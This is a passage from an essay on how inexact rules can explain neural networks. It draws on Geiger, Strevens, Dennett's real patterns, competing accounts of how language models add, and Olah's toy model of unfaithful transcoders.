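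Geiger and colleagues give the example of deciding whether two pairs of objects are of the same kind, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. A short algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose a network follows this algorithm except that it treats a circle and an oval as equal. Strictly speaking, the network implements a longer algorithm that includes this exception. Geiger and colleagues note that the theory also allows for approximate matches, but leave open when an approximation explains more than an exact account.

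They give two reasons why the short algorithm might be the better explanation. Simple algorithms may be more useful for predicting new cases. And if the network is part of a larger system that treats its wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them, the short algorithm also describes what the network is moving towards.

Another reason to accept the short algorithm as the right description, even though it is less accurate, is that it lets us trace the network's wrong answer to a misrepresentation. It seems natural to say the network answered wrongly because it represented the circle and the oval as equal when they were not. But if its algorithm includes an exception for circles and ovals, the network carried out that algorithm perfectly. We could still call the answer wrong, but we could no longer trace it to an internal state that misrepresents the shapes.

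An exact match can also explain very little. The experiments with flexible alignment maps suggested that a complicated enough map can make almost any algorithm fit. Geiger and colleagues accept that the network then implements the algorithm, because the map would in principle let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a system will do in new cases. If a child uses a general method for comparing things to tell whether two faces have the same expression, the same method should work for two arrows. A map that works only for the faces on the test gives no reason to expect success with arrows.

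The strict view is therefore most plausible if it requires a rule to correspond to something in the network, rather than to be perfectly accurate. The description "This part stores whether the two objects are equal, and it is right for 99 pairs out of 100" identifies a part, what it does, and how often the description fails. A model of the lookup calculator that refers to a running total doesn't identify any part of it, even if the model gets every answer right, because the calculator keeps no running total.

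### Leaving things out on purpose

Philosophers often distinguish abstraction, which leaves out something true, from idealisation, which adds something false. Leaving a pendulum's colour out of an account of its swing is abstraction, while treating its string as weightless is idealisation. Michael Strevens argues that both can improve an explanation. He starts with a full account of an event's causes and removes everything he can while the account still implies that the event happens, which leaves only what made a difference. For Strevens, stating an idealisation such as "gas molecules have no size" is a way of saying that their size makes no difference to the behaviour in question.

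Angela Potochnik goes further and thinks scientists can reasonably idealise away even important influences if doing so reveals a causal pattern they care about. Craver and Kaplan deny that more detail always improves a mechanistic explanation. They hold that only relevant detail helps, and that relevance depends on exactly what someone wants to explain. The strict view is therefore closer to Strevens's than it first appears.

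In a draft paper, *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories*, King (2025) offers a test for when a simple model can stand in for a fuller one. If the fuller model explains a result, the simpler one does too, provided that the result still follows from the simpler model and that the simpler model can be reached from the fuller one by leaving out details, rounding or grouping things together. Showing that these steps are harmless requires the fuller model, so the test can't be used when nobody knows that model.

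Neural networks suit this test well because researchers have the complete model in the weights and can check by ablation whether an omission matters. They can use the weights to show that an omission is harmless, even if nobody would want a list of weights as an explanation.

Whether an omission is harmless depends on the question. If a circuit favors "Mary" slightly less strongly than the network does, the difference is irrelevant to why the network outputs "Mary", because both give the same answer, but it matters to someone who wants to know why the network favors "Mary" as strongly as it does.

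This defence doesn't cover every inexact rule. If a rule mispredicts the network's answer on 2% of inputs, then by Strevens's standard it can't explain those answers, because they don't follow from it. The rule may still explain the other 98% if researchers can show that what they left out makes no difference there. Potochnik is more generous, since she thinks a pattern can be worth knowing even where other causes disturb it.

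### Dennett's bar codes

Some philosophers think a pattern can be real even if it has many exceptions. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) asks whether beliefs are real or only a useful fiction for predicting what people will do. To answer this, it first considers a simpler kind of pattern.

Dennett had a computer print six copies of a pattern, labelled A to F, and reverse some of the dots at random. The pattern has ten rows of 90 dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, so the pattern shows five black bars. You could send someone one of these pictures by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the bars and then identifying the dots that don't fit.

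The table compares the two methods. It allows 50 bits for describing the bars and giving the number of exceptions, and uses the same efficient code for exceptions as the earlier worked example.

| Picture | Dots reversed | Bars plus exceptions | Saving over 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 120 bits | 780 |
| B | 10% | 468 bits | 432 |
| A and C | 25% | 775 bits | 125 |
| E | 33% | 868 bits | 32 |
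| F | 50% | 945 bits | None |

For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anyone has found that description. By this standard, the bars are real in pictures A to E, even though a third of the dots in E are wrong. The bars have disappeared in F, although the same program printed it.

People can treat the exceptions in different ways. Someone who needs an exact copy of picture A has to list them all. Someone else may only want to know that it shows bars with 25% noise, and for that person A and C have the same pattern. A third person may ignore the noise altogether. Researchers who report a circuit's average faithfulness take the second approach, because they state how large the errors are but not where they occur.

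Dennett then imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones expects plain bars and is wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown claims to have found the real pattern. Jones replies that the simple one also makes money and leaves time for more bets. At even odds, Jones gains 34 cents on average for every dollar bet, and Brown gains 90 cents. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones earns slightly more.

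Dennett thinks that Jones's and Brown's patterns are both real, and that the choice between them depends on how serious errors are and how much effort each person can spend. Researchers face the same trade-off when they choose a point on a Pareto frontier.

Dennett's other example, the Game of Life, is even closer to a network. It is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell turns off. This rule has no exceptions and determines everything that happens, as the weights and program do in a network. People who watch the grid soon notice gliders, groups of five cells that move diagonally across it. Tracking gliders takes far less work than updating every cell, but a rule about them is inexact, because it holds only when no other cells get in the way.

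McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that this standard can't separate real patterns from spurious ones. Any set of data can be split into a pattern and a remainder in endless ways, and the remainder needn't be an error. For example, the sea surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. Subtracting that shape leaves a pattern due to gravity, with the sea around Iceland about 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds produce further patterns. McAllister concludes that if any pattern corresponds to something in the world, they all do.

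That conclusion assumes that differences between patterns in data are our only guide to differences in the world. With a network, researchers can also change the part that supposedly produces a pattern and check whether the pattern changes as predicted. The results are more data, which someone could again split up in many ways, but far fewer explanations will fit them.

It also matters which data a pattern compresses. If the data are only outputs, repeated addition is as real a pattern in the lookup calculator as in the one that adds. Dennett's standard shows that an inexact rule can describe something real, but it shows that the rule describes a mechanism only if the data include the mechanism's parts.

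### More than one level

Williams and colleagues support their explanatory pluralism by arguing that mechanisms are nested. A neuroscientist may treat a nerve cell's firing as one step in a mechanism, then explain that step by another mechanism, the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither level is more mechanistic than the other. Two accounts of a network can therefore both be right if one describes how the other's parts work.

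But this defence works only if the two accounts are compatible. If one implies that a part holds the sum of two numbers and the other implies that the same part holds only the first number, they can't both be true. Williams and colleagues recommend testing an account by studying the network's parts directly and by looking for behavioural signs of particular algorithms, including how the network handles unusual cases and how its performance breaks down.

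### How do language models add?

Two studies of how language models do arithmetic show how hard it can be to decide whether accounts conflict. Both used GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and versions of Llama 3, but they reached quite different conclusions.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that the models they studied add by turning dials. On a dial with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. The digit at 180 degrees is 5, so 7 + 8 ends in 5. A dial with 100 positions gives the last two digits, but its positions are much closer together and easier to confuse.

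The researchers found signs of dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions in the models' activations, and of a straight line along which numbers increase. Each dial position can be stored as a cosine and a sine, so the four dials and the line take nine numbers in total. They call this representation a helix because a point that circles while moving along a line traces a spiral.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on one sum and replaced the activations for the first number with those for a different number. This raised the logit of the new answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Substituting the fitted helix's approximation of the new activations raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result.

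They propose that GPT-J adds as follows:

1. It represents each number as a helix.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position in the text.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the logit of the answer.

The third step could use a formula from trigonometry,

$$\cos(a + b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b,$$

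where $a$ and $b$ are the angles of the two numbers. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find this calculation in the network. They have good evidence that a helix for the sum appears, and little about how the network makes it.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general method. They found that many single neurons in Llama 3 8B respond to simple patterns. One responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the right answer, 158, along with those of many wrong ones. If another neuron raised the logits of numbers that end in 8, the two together would favour 158, 168 and 178, and further neurons could single out 158, so no single neuron would have to compute the answer.

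Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a model relies on a particular heuristic by zeroing all the neurons that followed it. Accuracy on problems where the heuristic applied fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because several heuristics contribute to each answer. In a separate experiment on Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

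| | Dials | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
| Problems | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | Four operations with numbers up to 1,000 |
| How well the selected parts work | 1% of the neurons are enough for 80% of prompts | The circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96 |
| How well the interpretation fits | Formulas for those neurons give about 75% of the performance of their real values | 91% of the most important neurons match a heuristic |

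The last two rows measure different things. The 0.96 shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right components, as measured by the correct answer's logit, but it would be the same if the heuristics described those components poorly. The 91% is closer to a test of the description, though a neuron counted as a match if its overlap with a heuristic's pattern exceeded a threshold of 0.6. For the dials, 75% of 80% suggests that the formulas alone are enough for about 60% of the prompts. These figures can't be used to rank the explanations because they come from different models, problems and tests.

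The accounts may also overlap. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 5 could be following a heuristic by reading a dial with ten positions. Nikankin and colleagues don't deny that models use periodic features of this kind, but consider them only part of the explanation, since many heuristics rely on them. If so, the network stores numbers on dials and its neurons apply heuristics to them.

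The remaining disagreement is whether the network first works out the sum and then reads off the answer, or whether the right answer simply gets the most support from many neurons. Dennett discusses a similar disagreement about beliefs. Jerry Fodor holds that the pattern in people's behaviour comes from an orderly process in the brain, partly hidden by noise. Dennett thinks the pattern could instead be the combined effect of many small causes, none of which follows the overall pattern.

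There is evidence that GPT-J stores the sum. At some layers, replacing the activations at the last position with a helix fitted for $a + b$ restored the right answer better than replacing them with a 27-dimensional statistical summary. This supports the account of the later layers. But many heuristic neurons in layers 14 to 18 might produce the helix for the sum, which would fill the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left.

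A follower of Craver and Kaplan could accept the helix as part of GPT-J's actual mechanism, because interventions on it have the predicted effects. They would treat the trigonometric formula as only a possible account of the third step. Dennett could regard both accounts as real patterns, with the dials as Jones's short description and the thousands of neurons as Brown's longer one. A pluralist could use the dials to study how numbers are stored and the heuristics to decide which neurons to remove. Strevens's standard is the hardest to meet, because nobody has shown that what the formulas miss makes no difference to the answers.

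### The right outputs by another route

The disagreement about addition concerns the workings of a network that nobody fully understands. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, considers a case in which the true mechanism is known. The network takes a list of numbers and removes any minus signs. It does this with two neurons for each number, one that passes on positive values and one that reverses negative values:

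$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network. A transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of part of a network from the same inputs, using as few active features as possible. On random data, it found the right solution. Olah then made one input appear repeatedly, a list of three 1s followed by zeros. The transcoder learned a feature that recognises this list and outputs it whole.

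The output is right, but the original network has no such feature. The network handles the three 1s separately, using three active neurons. The transcoder uses one special feature instead, so the pressure to use few features favours memorising the list. If the original network had also memorised the list, the same feature would have been a correct part of the explanation.

A small change to the input shows the difference. Suppose the special feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and outputs the result in all three places. For 1, 1, 1 it gives 1, 1, 1, as it should. For 1, 1, 0.9 it gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 if no other feature is active, while the network gives 1, 1, 0.9 because changing the third number affects only the third output.

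Olah used this fact to correct the transcoder, penalizing it during training whenever a small change to the input affected its outputs differently from the network's. The penalty removed the special feature, but some of the other features were still slightly off. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and the method has not been shown to work on a large model.

Transcoders that have to match the network after every layer have fewer ways to reach the same output by a different method. Olah compares this to sorting a list. Two methods can produce the same sorted list in different ways, but if the contents of memory also have to match after every step, they are probably the same method. The transcoder in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* replaced several steps with one-step shortcuts. Its features can contribute directly to later layers, which gives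 it more freedom to skip steps.

Olah separates this problem from a lack of simplicity. Using many features where one would do makes an explanation harder to understand, but everything in it may still be true. An explanation that produces the same outputs by a different mechanism from the network's can mislead people about what the network will do on new inputs. Strevens's defence of idealisation doesn't help here, because the special feature replaces the causes that made the difference with another cause, rather than just leaving out an irrelevant detail.

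### Three kinds of leftover error

Two rules that are each wrong 5% of the time can still need to be judged differently, because their errors may have different causes. The errors may have no pattern, they may come from a second mechanism that works alongside the one the rule describes, or they may show that the rule misdescribes the network's mechanism.

| Cause of the error | Craver and Kaplan | Strevens | Dennett | Williams and colleagues |
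|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | Accept the rule with its error rate | Leave out whatever makes no difference | The rule describes a real pattern with noise | Accept the rule if the errors are small enough for the task |
| Second mechanism | The rule describes part of the mechanism | Include the second mechanism if it affects the answer | Both patterns are real | Use whichever account suits the task, or both |
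| Wrong rule | Reject the rule | Reject the rule | The rule may still describe a pattern in the outputs | Reject it for editing, but perhaps keep it for prediction |

These verdicts are inferences from each view, since none of these philosophers discusses all three cases. The views differ most about a wrong rule that predicts well and much less about errors with no pattern, though those errors are the hardest to identify.

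A network usually gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so its errors relative to a rule are not random in the way that measurement errors are. Calling them noise means that nobody can describe them more briefly than by listing them. A shorter description may still exist, because a short rule can produce data that look random, as the rule for the Thue–Morse sequence does. Gładziejewski (2025) notes in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* that no general method can calculate the length of a string's shortest description. Researchers who find no order in the errors therefore can't be sure that none exists.

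Small errors are not necessarily noise. In trained transformers, some connections between features are side effects of several features sharing the same neurons. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports measurements of how these connections affect a model's performance, with both helpful and harmful ones at every size. Keeping only the largest connections would therefore include some that do harm and leave out some that help.

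A second mechanism is easier to test for, because removing it should make the rule more accurate. Suppose a rule about dials predicts 95% of a network's answers to sums, and the other answers seem to come from neurons that have memorised common sums. If researchers ablate those neurons and the network then follows the rule in 99% of cases, the rule correctly described one of the network's mechanisms but not the whole network. If ablating them changes nothing, the errors have some other cause. This test can fail when the two mechanisms share parts.

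A wrong rule's errors often disappear when someone finds a better rule of the same length. Gładziejewski gives the example of the 16-digit string 0110111001101110. A rule that writes 01101111 twice takes 8 bits, not counting the instruction to repeat, and gets two digits wrong. Allowing one bit for each error brings the total to 10 bits, which is less than the total for either a shorter rule with ten errors or a complete copy of the string. Both errors occur in the eighth digit of the repeated part, and writing 01101110 twice is just as short and gets every digit right. The two errors therefore came from the choice of rule, not from noise or a second process.

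Interventions can provide the same kind of warning. In the network that adds three numbers, a rule that describes a part as computing $x + y$ when it actually computes $y + z$ correctly predicts the results of some swaps but not others, depending on which numbers researchers swap. A rule that fails systematically when researchers change the part it describes is probably wrong about what that part does, even if it predicts most ordinary outputs.

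For addition, it isn't yet clear what kind of error the formulas for GPT-J's neurons leave. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the dials may be one of several methods, and found the helix for the sum less important in Llama 3.1 8B. But when they removed the helix for a number from GPT-J's activations, performance suffered about as much as when they removed those activations entirely. A second method that used another representation of the number should have preserved some of the performance, so any second method in GPT-J probably uses the same helix, as heuristic neurons might. This is enough evidence to call the helix part of GPT-J's mechanism for addition, but not to claim that GPT-J combines two numbers by trigonometry.
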